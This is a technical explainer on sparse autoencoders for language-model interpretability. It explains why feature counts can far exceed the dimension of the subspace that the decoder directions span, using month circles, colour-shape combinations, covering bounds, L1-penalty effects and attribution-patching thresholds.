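# Feature counts in sparse autoencoders and the dimension of the subspace they span

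## Sparse autoencoder features, their directions and the dimension of a span

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained on the internal activations of a language model. It takes an activation, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each unit that supplies a direction is called a feature. Many features respond to something a reader can recognise in the text, such as the name of a month, so SAEs have become a common tool in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network computes its answers.

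An SAE normally has far more features than the activation has numbers. Papers report how many of these features fire on a body of text, or how many affect the model's output, but neither count measures the number of dimensions the model uses. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, counted 249,566 features firing at one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B. Each activation there has 2,304 numbers, so the activations cannot occupy more than 2,304 dimensions.

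### The residual stream

Language models of the usual kind, transformers, cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector per token, which they update layer by layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, writes one layer as two additions to the stream h:

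h → h + Attn(h), then h → h + MLP(h)

The attention step brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) step transforms each token's vector separately. The vector has the same number of entries, d, in every layer.

Layers pass information to each other only through this vector, and its capacity is limited. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues also point out that the stream has no privileged basis. Rotating the whole space, and the matrices that act on it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so an individual coordinate of an activation has no particular meaning. Rotation preserves lengths, angles and the dimension of a subspace, so these are the quantities worth measuring.

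### From an activation to features and back

The encoder starts by giving every feature a score. It takes the inner product of the activation x with a vector belonging to that feature and adds a bias. A sparsity rule, σ, then sets most of the scores to zero. The decoder multiplies each surviving value by the feature's decoder direction and adds up the results, together with one constant vector. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, the collection of public SAEs for the Gemma 2 models:

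f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here f(x) is the list of activation values, x̂ is the reconstruction of x, and the columns of W_dec are the decoder directions, one for each of the m features. Lieberum and colleagues hold every column at length one during training, so the activation value alone gives the size of a feature's contribution. They call the SAE's units "latents" and keep "feature" for the concepts that the model itself may represent, but here the units are called features, as is more common. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) stress the difference between a feature's encoder vector, which determines when the feature activates, and its decoder vector, which determines what the feature adds to the stream. When people ask what dimension a set of features spans, they mean the span of the decoder directions.

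Three sparsity rules are in wide use. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and training adds a penalty on the sum of the activation values, which pushes more of them to zero. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) use it in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. JumpReLU, used in Gemma Scope, keeps a score if it exceeds a learned threshold for that feature and otherwise sets it to zero, and training penalises the number of active features. Under all three rules, training also minimises the squared distance between x and x̂. An SAE's L0 is the average number of features active on one token.

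L0 limits the dimension of each token's reconstruction. If 64 features are active on a token, the reconstruction (less the constant vector) is a weighted sum of 64 directions, so it lies in a subspace of at most 64 dimensions. Mendoza-Smith trained SAEs with an L0 of 64 on Pythia-70M, a small open model with d = 512, giving each SAE 4,096 features. Different tokens activate different sets of 64 features, so over a whole corpus the active directions may well span all 512 dimensions, the most they can span.

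Typical sizes are as follows; the ratios are simple division.

| Model | d | SAE width m | m ÷ d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 4,096 | 8 |
| GPT-2 | 768 | about 32,000 | about 43 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 16,384 to 1,048,576 | 7 to 455 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3,584 | 16,384 to 1,048,576 | 5 to 293 |

The GPT-2 figures come from the SAEs in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026). Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 16 million features on GPT-4. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes Google's second collection, Gemma Scope 2, which covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Engineers choose m before training. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma Scope includes SAEs of seven widths, each double the last, all trained on the same residual stream. The widest has 64 times as many features as the narrowest,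 but d is the same for all seven.

### Superposition

Researchers build SAEs wider than the stream because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. In d dimensions at most d directions can be mutually perpendicular, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with d. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposites, and at 90 percent it stored all five, as a pentagon. Features that share dimensions can interfere with each other. Neighbouring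 directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and cos 72° is about 0.31, so a measurement along one direction picks up about 31 percent of its neighbour's activity. This interference does little harm if the features rarely occur together.

Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. The width of an SAE isn't evidence either way, because an engineer chooses it. An SAE with a million features would have a million decoder directions even if the model represented only a thousand concepts.

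### Span, rank and eigenvalues

The remaining terms come from linear algebra. The vectors a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 0) and c = (1, 1, 0) in three-dimensional space are enough to introduce most of them.

A set of vectors is **linearly independent** if none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The vectors a and b are linearly independent, but a, b and c together are not, because c = a + b.

The **span** of a set of vectors is the set of all their weighted sums, with negative weights allowed. The span of a and b is the horizontal plane of points (x, y, 0), and adding c doesn't change it.

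The **rank** of a set of vectors is the dimension of its span, which equals the largest number of linearly independent vectors one can pick from the set. The set of a, b and c has rank 2.

An **orthonormal basis** of a subspace is a set of mutually perpendicular unit vectors that spans it. The vectors a and b form one for the horizontal plane, and so do (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6, 0). A subspace can have infinitely many orthonormal bases, but they all contain the same number of vectors, which is the subspace's dimension.

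The **projection** of a vector onto a subspace is the point in the subspace nearest to the vector. Projecting (3, 4, 5) onto the horizontal plane gives (3, 4, 0), which is 5 away from the original. If the columns of a matrix V are an orthonormal basis for the subspace, multiplying a vector by VVᵀ projects it onto that subspace. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) uses this notation for the subspaces belonging to individual concepts.

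**Covariance** describes how data points spread out around their average. The four points (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have an average of zero, so the variance of each coordinate is its mean squared value, which is 2 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The mean product of the two coordinates is 0. The covariance matrix has the variances on its diagonal and the mean product in the other entries.

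An eigenvector of a matrix is a nonzero vector that the matrix only scales, and its **eigenvalue** is the scaling factor. For a covariance matrix, the eigenvectors are perpendicular axes of the cloud, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its axis (here, 2 and 0.5). The number of non-zero eigenvalues is the dimension of the cloud around its average. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds these axes and ranks them by eigenvalue.

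A set of n vectors in d dimensions has rank at most min(n, d), and it has rank n only if the vectors are linearly independent. The rank can't exceed n because an independent subset can't contain more vectors than the whole set. It can't exceed d because finding weights that make d + 1 vectors sum to zero means solving d equations in d + 1 unknowns, which always has a solution other than all zeros. The five pentagon directions have rank 2, and even the exponentially many almost-perpendicular directions in d dimensions have rank at most d.

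In the narrowest Gemma-2-2B SAE in the table, therefore, at most 2,304 well-chosen decoder directions are enough to build all the others, so at least 14,080 of the 16,384 are weighted sums of the rest. In the widest SAE, at least 1,046,272 are.

### Twelve months in a plane

The number of features can exceed the dimension of the subspace they span even when there are far fewer than d features, as with the months of the year. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped SAE decoder directions by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two directions, and examined what each group reconstructed. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found a group whose reconstructions place the months around a circle in calendar order. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, moving an activation to another month's position on a circle changed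 the model's answers to questions such as what month comes four months after January.

In an idealised example, an SAE has twelve month features whose decoder directions are unit vectors in a single plane, 30 degrees apart. If January is at (1, 0), then February is at (cos 30°, sin 30°) ≈ (0.87, 0.50) and April is at (0, 1). February is therefore about 0.87 × January + 0.50 × April, and the remaining months are also weighted sums of January and April. The 12 features span a subspace of dimension 2. In Gemma-2-2B, 2,302 dimensions would be perpendicular to this plane.

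"Dimension" here means the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the points. A circle is a one-dimensional curve, since one angle locates any point on it, but no single line contains it. Dalili and Mahdavi likewise note that a concept's subspace can have more dimensions than the curve or surface on which the concept's values lie.

Suppose this toy SAE has encoder vectors equal to its decoder directions and zero biases, and its input is the April vector (0, 1). April then scores 1, March and May score 0.87, February and June 0.50, January and July 0, and the other five months have negative scores. Plain ReLU keeps the five features with positive scores, and their contributions add up to (0, 3), which is three times the length of the input. TopK with k = 1 keeps only April and returns exactly (0, 1), as does JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.9. With either of these, one feature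 is active on the April token and twelve are active over the year, while the plane they span has two dimensions. January and April are enough to span the plane because a linear span allows negative coefficients. They could not replace the other ten features in this SAE, because activation values are never negative and July, for example, is −1 × January.

Real month representations take up more than two dimensions. Engels and colleagues usually see the circle in the second and third principal components, because the first varies with the intensity of the representation. The whole shape is therefore closer to a cone and needs at least three dimensions. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive the circle from the fact that how often two months appear together in text depends mainly on the interval between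 them. In their theory, each month has a pair of coordinates that go through one cycle a year, another pair that go through two, and so on, with amplitudes that shrink as the frequency rises. Twelve vectors whose average is zero can therefore span up to eleven dimensions, though they vary only slightly along most of them.

The spacing around a ring is also only approximately even. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured the similar ring of weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B and found neighbouring days between 44 and 60 degrees apart, compared with about 51 in a regular heptagon. They also found that the model represents the weekdays as seven separate states, with nothing meaningful between them. This matters for steering a model along the ring, but it does not affect the dimension, because seven points around a circle span the same plane as the full circle.

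The number of SAE features that represent the months depends on the counting method. In a Mistral-7B SAE, Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 features for their responses to month names. The twelve that contributed most to the month representation, which do not correspond to one per month, accounted for 28 percent of the selected features' activation on month names. Researchers call this spreading of one underlying feature over several SAE features "feature splitting."

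### Three separate questions

The number of features that pass a test depends on the width of the SAE and the threshold of the test. The dimension that their decoder directions span is a rank. A list of eigenvalues describes how evenly the data's variance is spread across that span, and a single number can only summarise the list. Variations on the month example change one of these three properties without changing others. In each row below, every token activates one feature with value 1, and the eigenvalues are those of the covariance of the resulting vectors.

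| Arrangement | Features | Dimension | Non-zero eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve months, all equally common | 12 | 2 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| A direction every 10 degrees, all equally common | 36 | 2 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Twelve months; January and July 45% of tokens each, the others 1% each | 12 | 2 | 0.94, 0.06 |
| Twelve months, nudged alternately 0.01 above and below the plane | 12 | 3 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.0001 |

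Tripling the number of features changes neither the plane nor how the data is distributed in it. Making January and July dominant doesn't change the feature count or the rank, but it puts 94 percent of the variance along one line. In the last row, the exact rank rises to 3 because of a direction that holds 0.01 percent of the variance. For most purposes, an analyst would want to call that arrangement two-dimensional.

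Sarkar and Deka counted the features whose estimated effect on Gemma-2-2B's output cleared a fixed threshold. With SAEs matched for L0, the count rose from 328 at the narrowest width to 1,427 at the widest. With unmatched SAEs it reached 28,801, more than twelve times d, although causal dimension as they define it cannot exceed 2,304. They answer that several features can clear the threshold along the same direction, so the limit applies to the rank of the spanned subspace and not to the number of features. This is algebraically correct, and it applies equally to the smaller counts. Although 1,427 is below 2,304, those features may span fewer than 1,427 dimensions, just as the twelve month features span only two.

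## Why training places more features in a subspace than it has dimensions

About D features should be enough to reconstruct everything in a subspace of dimension D. (The exact minimum is D + 1 because activation values cannot be negative. A line, for example, needs one feature for each direction.) Trained SAEs often use many more because training also favors sparsity, and activating one well-placed feature is sparser than activating several basis directions. Reconstruction alone would not require the extra features, since they add nothing to the span.

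### Covering a subspace with few active features

Suppose a model represents a concept as a vector of fixed length t that can point in any direction in a three-dimensional subspace, and the SAE may activate only one feature for it on each token. Each feature can reproduce only points on its own line, so the SAE needs a line close to every point on a sphere of radius t. If the error must stay within 10 percent of t, each line covers two small caps at opposite ends of the sphere, which together make up about 1/200 of its surface. The SAE therefore needs at least 200 directions, although three would span the space. Halving the permitted error quarters the area of each cap and raises the minimum to 800.

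With two features active at once, the minimum number of features is far lower. Each pair of directions spans a plane, and the points near that plane form a band around the sphere. At 10 percent error, each band covers a tenth of the surface, so the SAE needs at least ten pairs, which requires at least five directions. With three features active, any basis can represent every point exactly.

| Permitted error | One active feature | Two active | Three active |
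|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of t | 50 | 4 | 3 |
| 10% of t | 200 | 5 | 3 |
| 5% of t | 800 | 7 | 3 |

These minimums come from comparing areas and allow negative activation values. Without negative values, the figures for one active feature roughly double.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version. If at most k features may be active on a concept of dimension D, with k smaller than D, and the error must not exceed ε, then the number of directions N satisfies

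N ≥ C · (t/ε)^((D − k)/k)

The proof also compares areas. Any k directions span a subspace of at most k dimensions, and the band of points on the sphere within ε of that subspace has an area of at most a constant times (ε/t)^(D − k). N directions contain at most kN^k groups of up to k directions. The bands around the subspaces these groups span must cover the concept's whole range, so kN^k times the maximum area of a band must be at least the area of that range. Solving for N gives the bound. Directions that point partly out of the concept's subspace don't reduce the number needed, because projecting onto that subspace never increases the distance to a point inside it.

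With k = 1 and D = 3, the exponent is 2, so halving the error multiplies the bound by four, as in the table. With k = 2 and the same D, the exponent is one half, and halving the error multiplies the bound by about 1.4. With k = 1 and D = 10, halving the error multiplies it by 512. The constant C depends on D, k and the breadth of the concept's range, so the theorem describes how the count grows but not its value.

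Dalili and Mahdavi illustrated this with 726 SAE reconstructions of words about time in GPT-2. It took ten principal components to capture 90 percent of the variance in these reconstructions. They approximated each reconstruction with one decoder direction chosen from a set of N. The largest error fell slowly as N grew, as expected from an exponent of nine.

The theorem assumes that a concept's values fill a patch of the sphere without gaps, and real concepts often don't. The vectors for the twelve months, for example, are twelve isolated points, so they never need more than twelve features, however small the permitted error. A smooth curve has no gaps, but it doesn't fill a patch of a sphere in three or more dimensions. With one active feature, the number of directions needed to follow the curve grows at most in proportion to t/ε, whatever the dimension of the subspace around it.

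The bound also requires k to be smaller than D. Dalili and Mahdavi extend it to activations that contain noise and several concepts at once, but k is then the total number of features active on the token. If an SAE activates 64 features on every token, the extended bound applies only to concepts of more than 64 dimensions, so it does not apply to the subspace spanned by the twelve average month vectors, which has at most twelve.

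### The L1 penalty

Even when enough features may be active to use a whole basis, extra directions can lower the loss. This happens when training penalises the sum of the activation values, known as the L1 penalty. For an input h, decoder directions d_j and activation values a_j, the loss is

½‖h − Σ a_j d_j‖² + λ Σ |a_j|

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Take the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), a λ of 1 and the input (3, 3). Exact reconstruction needs activation values of 3 and 3. Lowering each value a little adds almost nothing to the squared error and saves penalty in direct proportion, so the best values are 2 and 2. This shrinkage leaves a residual of (1, 1). The loss is 1 for the error plus 4 for the penalty, 5 in all.

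Adding a third feature with the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) can lower the loss further. This direction has an inner product of 1.41 with the residual, so giving the feature a small activation δ lowers the error term by about 1.41δ and raises the penalty by only δ. If all three activations can adjust, the loss is lowest when the two original features are off and the diagonal one has an activation of 3.24. The loss falls from 5 to 3.74, and the three directions still span two dimensions.

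Theorem 2 of Dalili and Mahdavi shows that this works for any new direction in the subspace that doesn't lie along a basis vector. Suppose the decoder directions are an orthonormal basis, λ is smaller than t/√D, and every coordinate of the input is larger than λ in absolute value. The residual then has size λ along every axis. If the new unit direction has coordinates c₁ to c_D, and their signs match those of the input, its inner product with the residual is

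λ(|c₁| + … + |c_D|)

The sum in brackets is greater than 1 for every unit vector off the axes, so a small activation value removes more from the loss than the λ per unit it adds. Their Proposition 2 shows that, for inputs distributed evenly over the sphere, the average loss falls by at least ½λ²(|c₁| + … + |c_D| − 1)², multiplied by the share of inputs that meet the conditions on sign and size.

A further theorem covers SAEs of fixed width, where no feature can be added. It considers an SAE whose features are a basis plus spare features that duplicate basis directions. Rotating one duplicate by an arbitrarily small angle towards the diagonal lowers the average loss, so such an SAE is not at a local minimum.

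The gain from each further direction shrinks quickly. Activation values that exactly reconstruct a point on a circle of radius t must sum to at least t, and to more if the point lies between two directions. With four evenly spaced directions, the sum for the worst-placed point is 41 percent more than t. The excess falls to 8 percent with eight directions, 3.5 percent with twelve and less than 1 percent with 24. A wide SAE can always reduce its loss on a common concept a little by adding directions, but using those features elsewhere may reduce the total loss more.

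The theorems apply only to the L1 penalty and assume the best possible activation values for each input, which a real encoder only approximates. For penalties on the number of active features, as in JumpReLU training, Engels and colleagues give an informal argument. If only two directions span a two-dimensional concept, both usually have to be active when the concept is present, so the penalty favours a larger set of directions from which fewer need to be active.

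TopK training has no penalty on activation values, and Dalili and Mahdavi note that their analysis doesn't show that it must produce a fragmented dictionary. There is still some pressure toward fragmentation, because the k active features have to describe everything on the token. If a concept uses one of them instead of two, the other can describe something else.

### Combining colours and shapes

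Redundancy can also arise from independent concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn one feature for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two features. A wider SAE might learn a feature for each of the nine combinations, so a blue square activates only one. *Tree SAE* (2026) similarly notes that a "red triangle" feature can give the same reconstruction loss as separate "red" and "triangle" features at a lower L0. The combined feature also lowers the L1 penalty. If the colour and shape vectors are perpendicular and have length one, the separate features' activations sum to 2, while the combined feature's activation is √2, about 1.41.

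Replacing the six separate features with nine combined ones increases the number of features but lowers the dimension of their span. Call the colour vectors r, g and b and the shape vectors u, v and w, and suppose that all six are linearly independent, so that the separate features span six dimensions. Each combined feature is one colour plus one shape, such as r + u. (Rescaling it to length one doesn't affect the span.) In any weighted sum of combined features, the colour coefficients therefore have the same total as the shape coefficients. This condition removes one dimension, so the nine features span at most five.

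They span exactly five, because r + u, r + v, r + w, g + u and b + u are linearly independent. The other four follow from them, for example:

g + v = (g + u) + (r + v) − (r + u)

The same reasoning gives pq combinations of p colours and q shapes, with a span of p + q − 1 dimensions.

| SAE | Features | Active per input | Dimension of span |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 colours and 3 shapes, separate | 6 | 2 | 6 |
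| 3 colours and 3 shapes, combined | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 colours and 10 shapes, separate | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| 10 colours and 10 shapes, combined | 100 | 1 | 19 |

Both SAEs are trained on the same network. If every input has one colour and one shape, each with its vector at full strength, the activations span only five dimensions, and the separate features span one more. The rank of a decoder therefore also depends somewhat on which features the SAE learned, though far less than the number of features does.

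Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in language models by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE expressed each of these directions as a sparse sum of its own directions. A feature for Einstein broke down into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. These components resembled features that smaller SAEs had learned directly.

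They also compared eight GPT-2 SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 features, by moving features from one SAE into another. Some features from the larger SAE improved the smaller one's reconstruction, so they carried information the smaller SAE had missed. Others repeated information it already represented, and made its reconstruction worse unless they replaced existing features. A larger SAE therefore adds both new information and finer versions of the smaller SAE's features.

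Leask and colleagues classed a GPT-2 feature as novel if its cosine similarity to every direction in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. A feature can be novel in this sense without adding a dimension. For example, the diagonal of a cube is a weighted sum of the three edges that meet at its corner, but its cosine similarity to each edge is only 0.58.

Hierarchical concepts can also increase the number of features. *Tree SAE* describes splitting as producing features such as "punctuation mark and comma" and "punctuation mark and question" with no general feature for punctuation. In feature absorption, a related problem, the general feature exists but fails to activate on some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. The specific feature must then also supply the general component.

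### Synthetic features of known dimension

Nobody knows the true dimension of a concept in a real model, so Dalili and Mahdavi built artificial activations with known subspaces. Each 768-dimensional activation was the sum of four concepts plus a little noise. The concepts came from a set of 256, with dimensions from 1 to 16. They trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 features at L0 values of 64 and 32. For each concept, they counted the features that supplied 90 percent of the activity inside its subspace, measured by squared length. They averaged the results over three training runs.

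| Dimension of concept | Features at L0 = 64 | Features at L0 = 32 | Variance explained at L0 = 64 | Variance explained at L0 = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 8.1 | 8.0 | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| 8 | 17.9 | 15.0 | 96.6% | 96.7% |
| 12 | 25.9 | 22.7 | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| 16 | 31.8 | 646.8 | 92.6% | 47.1% |

At an L0 of 64, the SAE used about two features per dimension, as expected if it gave each axis one feature for the positive direction and one for the negative. This L0 allows an average of 16 active features for each of the four concepts, which is enough for the largest, with 16 dimensions. At an L0 of 32, the average falls to eight. The number of features for 16-dimensional concepts rose twentyfold, while the numbers for smaller concepts hardly changed.

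The covering argument predicts this direction, although the theorem doesn't strictly apply because 32 active features are still more than 16 dimensions. The SAE also covered the large concepts poorly, losing more than half of their variance. The figure of 646.8 may therefore overstate how many features the SAE devoted to each one. The measure includes any feature whose direction points partly into the subspace, so when a concept's own features contribute little, small contributions from unrelated features make up more of the total.

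The count also depends on what the SAE treats as a unit. Dalili and Mahdavi's design activates decoder directions in groups. With groups of 16 directions, it needed 1.2 groups on average to capture a 16-dimensional concept, and with groups of eight it needed 2.1. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) studied another grouped design on artificial curves and surfaces and found that some of them were still split, almost always across exactly two groups. The two groups captured nearly perpendicular parts of the concept, so the higher count did not mean that the directions were redundant.

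### Clusters in published SAEs

Dalili and Mahdavi looked for redundancy among the decoder directions of published SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral-7B. In a Mistral-7B SAE, they linked any two directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 and treated each connected set as a cluster. For GPT-2, they used spectral clustering, which also groups directions by similarity. For every cluster of more than three directions, they divided the number of directions by the number of principal components needed to explain at least 80 percent of their variance. The median ratio was 2.18 in GPT-2 and 1.67 in Mistral-7B.

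These ratios need a baseline, because the method gives a result above 1 even without any redundancy. For a cluster of ten perpendicular directions, PCA subtracts their average, which leaves nine equal eigenvalues, and eight of these are enough to reach 80 percent of the variance. The ratio is then 10/8, or 1.25. For perpendicular clusters of other sizes, it lies between 1.25 and 1.5. The GPT-2 median is clearly above this range, but the Mistral-7B median is only slightly above it. The ratios also describe only directions similar enough to form a cluster, so they are not estimates for the whole SAE.

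Dalili and Mahdavi found 77 month features in Mistral-7B by selecting every feature that was active on at least 20 percent of the occurrences of some month's name and on fewer than 1 percent of unrelated tokens. The same rule selected eight groups in their own SAE, two of which accounted for 67 percent of the selected groups' activity on month names. The 77 features far outnumber the eleven dimensions that the twelve average month vectors can span around their mean. But a feature that passes the test can also encode something about the surrounding sentence, so the 77 directions need not all lie in the span of those twelve averages.

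### Curved concepts in Llama-3.1-8B

Researchers call curves such as the ring of months, and their higher-dimensional counterparts, manifolds. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways an SAE can represent one. In capture, the same small group of features is active at every point on the manifold, and the group has no more features than the surrounding subspace has dimensions. In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch of the manifold, so the number of features depends on the manifold's size rather than its dimension. In dilution, several overlapping features are active at each point, and the set changes gradually along the manifold.

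They prove that capture is possible if k decoder directions span the subspace, the SAE reconstructs the manifold well, and no two directions in the whole dictionary have an absolute cosine similarity of 1/(2k − 1) or more. Under these conditions, an idealised procedure for choosing active features finds the right group of k. The last condition rules out having more than k directions in the subspace, because any k + 1 directions in k dimensions include a pair with an absolute cosine of at least 1/k, which is above the limit whenever k is 2 or more. In a plane, for example, the limit is 1/3, but any three directions include a pair with an absolute cosine of at least 1/2. The theorem therefore shows that a compact dictionary works if training finds one, which is compatible with Dalili and Mahdavi's proof that the L1 penalty pulls training away from such a dictionary.

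Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five types, including L1, JumpReLU and TopK, on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. The SAEs had eight or sixteen times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, and most had an L0 of 64, 128 or 256. To reconstruct the manifolds of concepts such as colours, days, years, ages and temperatures, they added features one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of features exceeded the dimension of the subspace containing each manifold. They place the SAEs in the dilution regime, where the number of features is often at least ten times that dimension.

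Bhalla and colleagues observed this redundancy in SAEs that included TopK models, whose training the L1 theorems don't cover. The concepts also had far fewer dimensions than the SAEs had active features, a case the covering theorem leaves out. So neither the L1 theorems nor the covering theorem alone explains all of the redundancy.

The individual features show how an SAE divides up a concept. To represent calendar years, most of the SAEs had features for the last digit, which became active every ten years, and features for the decade. This is closer to having separate features for colour and shape than to having each feature cover its own range of years. For days of the week, different features responded to different days. An SAE can divide a manifold in many ways that reconstruct it about equally well, which is one reason two training runs can produce different features.

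In a synthetic test with 48 manifolds in 128 dimensions, Bhalla and colleagues found that tightening the limit on active features (L0) doesn't always increase redundancy. The SAE captured the manifolds best at an intermediate limit. With too few active features, unrelated manifolds shared features, and with too many, surplus features were active at every point. The effect of L0 on the feature count thus depends on whether the SAE starts with too few active features or too many.

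Their work is also relevant to the cluster ratios. They took the three most relevant features for each of colours, days and temperature, and tested which similarity measures would sort the nine features back into their three groups. Measures based on which features are active together separated the groups clearly, but the cosine similarity of decoder directions did not. The test covered only nine features, but the result suggests that clustering by cosine similarity can miss features that belong to the same concept.

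### How many features one manifold can take

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, ask how an SAE of a given width would divide its features among all the concepts in a model. They assume that concept i occurs with frequency p_i and that the SAE's loss on that concept is L_i(n_i) when n_i features represent it. Training minimises the total Σ p_i L_i(n_i) over the n_i, subject to a fixed total width.

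If every concept is a single direction that is either present or absent, giving a concept more than one feature doesn't help, so an SAE with N features represents the N most common concepts. More features can improve the representation of a manifold, because each one makes the tiling of the manifold slightly finer. Michaud and colleagues trained L1 SAEs on points on a circle and found that the loss continued to fall until the SAE had dozens of features, all in the same two-dimensional plane.

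Adding another feature to tile a common manifold can reduce an SAE's loss more than adding the first feature for a rare concept, because each improvement is weighted by how often the concept occurs. Suppose that the frequency of the i-th most common concept falls as i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a manifold falls as n^−β when n features tile it. If β is greater than α, the returns from tiling diminish quickly, and the number of concepts the SAE represents grows in proportion to its width. If β is smaller than α, that number grows only as the width to the power (1+β)/(1+α), so a wider SAE uses a larger share of its features for tiling.

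A single manifold can cause this. In one simulation, the most common concept was a manifold with a β well below α, and all the others were single directions. An SAE with 100 million features represented only 3 million concepts, so about 97 million features went to the manifold. In a real SAE like this, the number of features that fire would mostly reflect how finely training had tiled one subspace.

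Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way, because nobody has measured α or β for a language model. One reason to doubt it is that in their own experiments, the SAEs stopped tiling and the loss levelled off early when the points' distance from the origin varied between 0.5 and 2. This is probably because a ReLU feature uses a fixed bias to pick out an arc. With a bias of −0.9, the feature responds within 26 degrees of its direction at radius 1, within 63 degrees at radius 2 and not at all at radius 0.5, so a tiling that fits one radius doesn't fit another. The month representations that Engels and colleagues found vary in radius, which would limit this kind of tiling, though SAEs trained on real models still use many features for months.

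## How activation and causal thresholds set the feature count

When an SAE spreads one direction or manifold over many features, how many of them a published count includes depends on the test each feature must pass. A **firing count** is the number of features that activate more often than a chosen frequency on some body of text. A **causal count** is the number of features whose estimated effect on the model's output exceeds a chosen threshold, ε. Neither test compares features with each other, so a feature that duplicates another passes as easily as one that adds a dimension.

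### Firing counts

The number of features that fire depends on the amount of text as well as on the SAE. The loosest cutoff, used in *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), counts a feature as alive if it fires at least once on the evaluation text. A feature that is active on one token in 100,000 has a 22 percent chance of firing in a sample of 25,000 tokens and is almost certain to fire in a sample of a million. Requiring a minimum firing frequency reduces this dependence on sample size, but the count then depends on the frequency chosen.

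Sarkar and Deka counted the features that met a minimum activation frequency on 200 passages from Pile-10k, a small collection of general text. In the narrowest SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, 15,973 of the 16,384 features passed, about seven times the dimension of the residual stream. In an SAE for Pythia-410M, only 27,506 of 65,536 passed. Sarkar and Deka attribute the difference to that SAE's training, which left 58 percent of its features dead, rather than to the model.

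### Attribution patching

Activation patching measures a feature's effect directly. The researcher runs the model on a prompt, replaces one activation with its value from another prompt, lets the rest of the computation continue, and records how much some measure of the output changes. This takes a separate run for every feature on every prompt, or about 3.3 million runs for 16,384 features and 200 prompts.

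Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced a faster approximation that estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. For an SAE feature, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the feature's activation value, a.
2. Choose a replacement value, a′, usually the feature's value on a second prompt.
3. Use a backward pass to find the gradient g of the output measure with respect to the residual stream. It gives the rate at which the measure changes as the stream moves in any direction.
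4. Take the inner product of g with the feature's decoder direction. Raising the activation by one adds exactly one copy of that direction to the stream, so the inner product is the estimated effect of one unit of activation.
5. Multiply by the change in activation, a′ − a.

Suppose a feature has an activation of 3, the replacement value is 0, and the inner product is 0.2. The estimated effect is (0 − 3) × 0.2 = −0.6. The attribution score is the average over prompts of the effect's absolute value, which is 0.6 here.

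The feature count can depend on whether we take absolute values before or after averaging effects across prompts. If a feature raises the output measure by 0.6 on one prompt and lowers it by 0.6 on another, its average effect is zero, but its average absolute effect is 0.6. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) define a component's true contribution as the absolute value of its average effect, but they take absolute values before averaging for its attribution score so that opposite effects don't cancel. With a fixed threshold, taking absolute values first can raise the count but not lower it.

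Averaging also lowers the scores of rare features. A feature that is active on one token in 10,000, with an effect of 1,000ε each time, has an average score of 0.1ε and fails the test. Kramár and colleagues note the same problem with components that matter on a single prompt.

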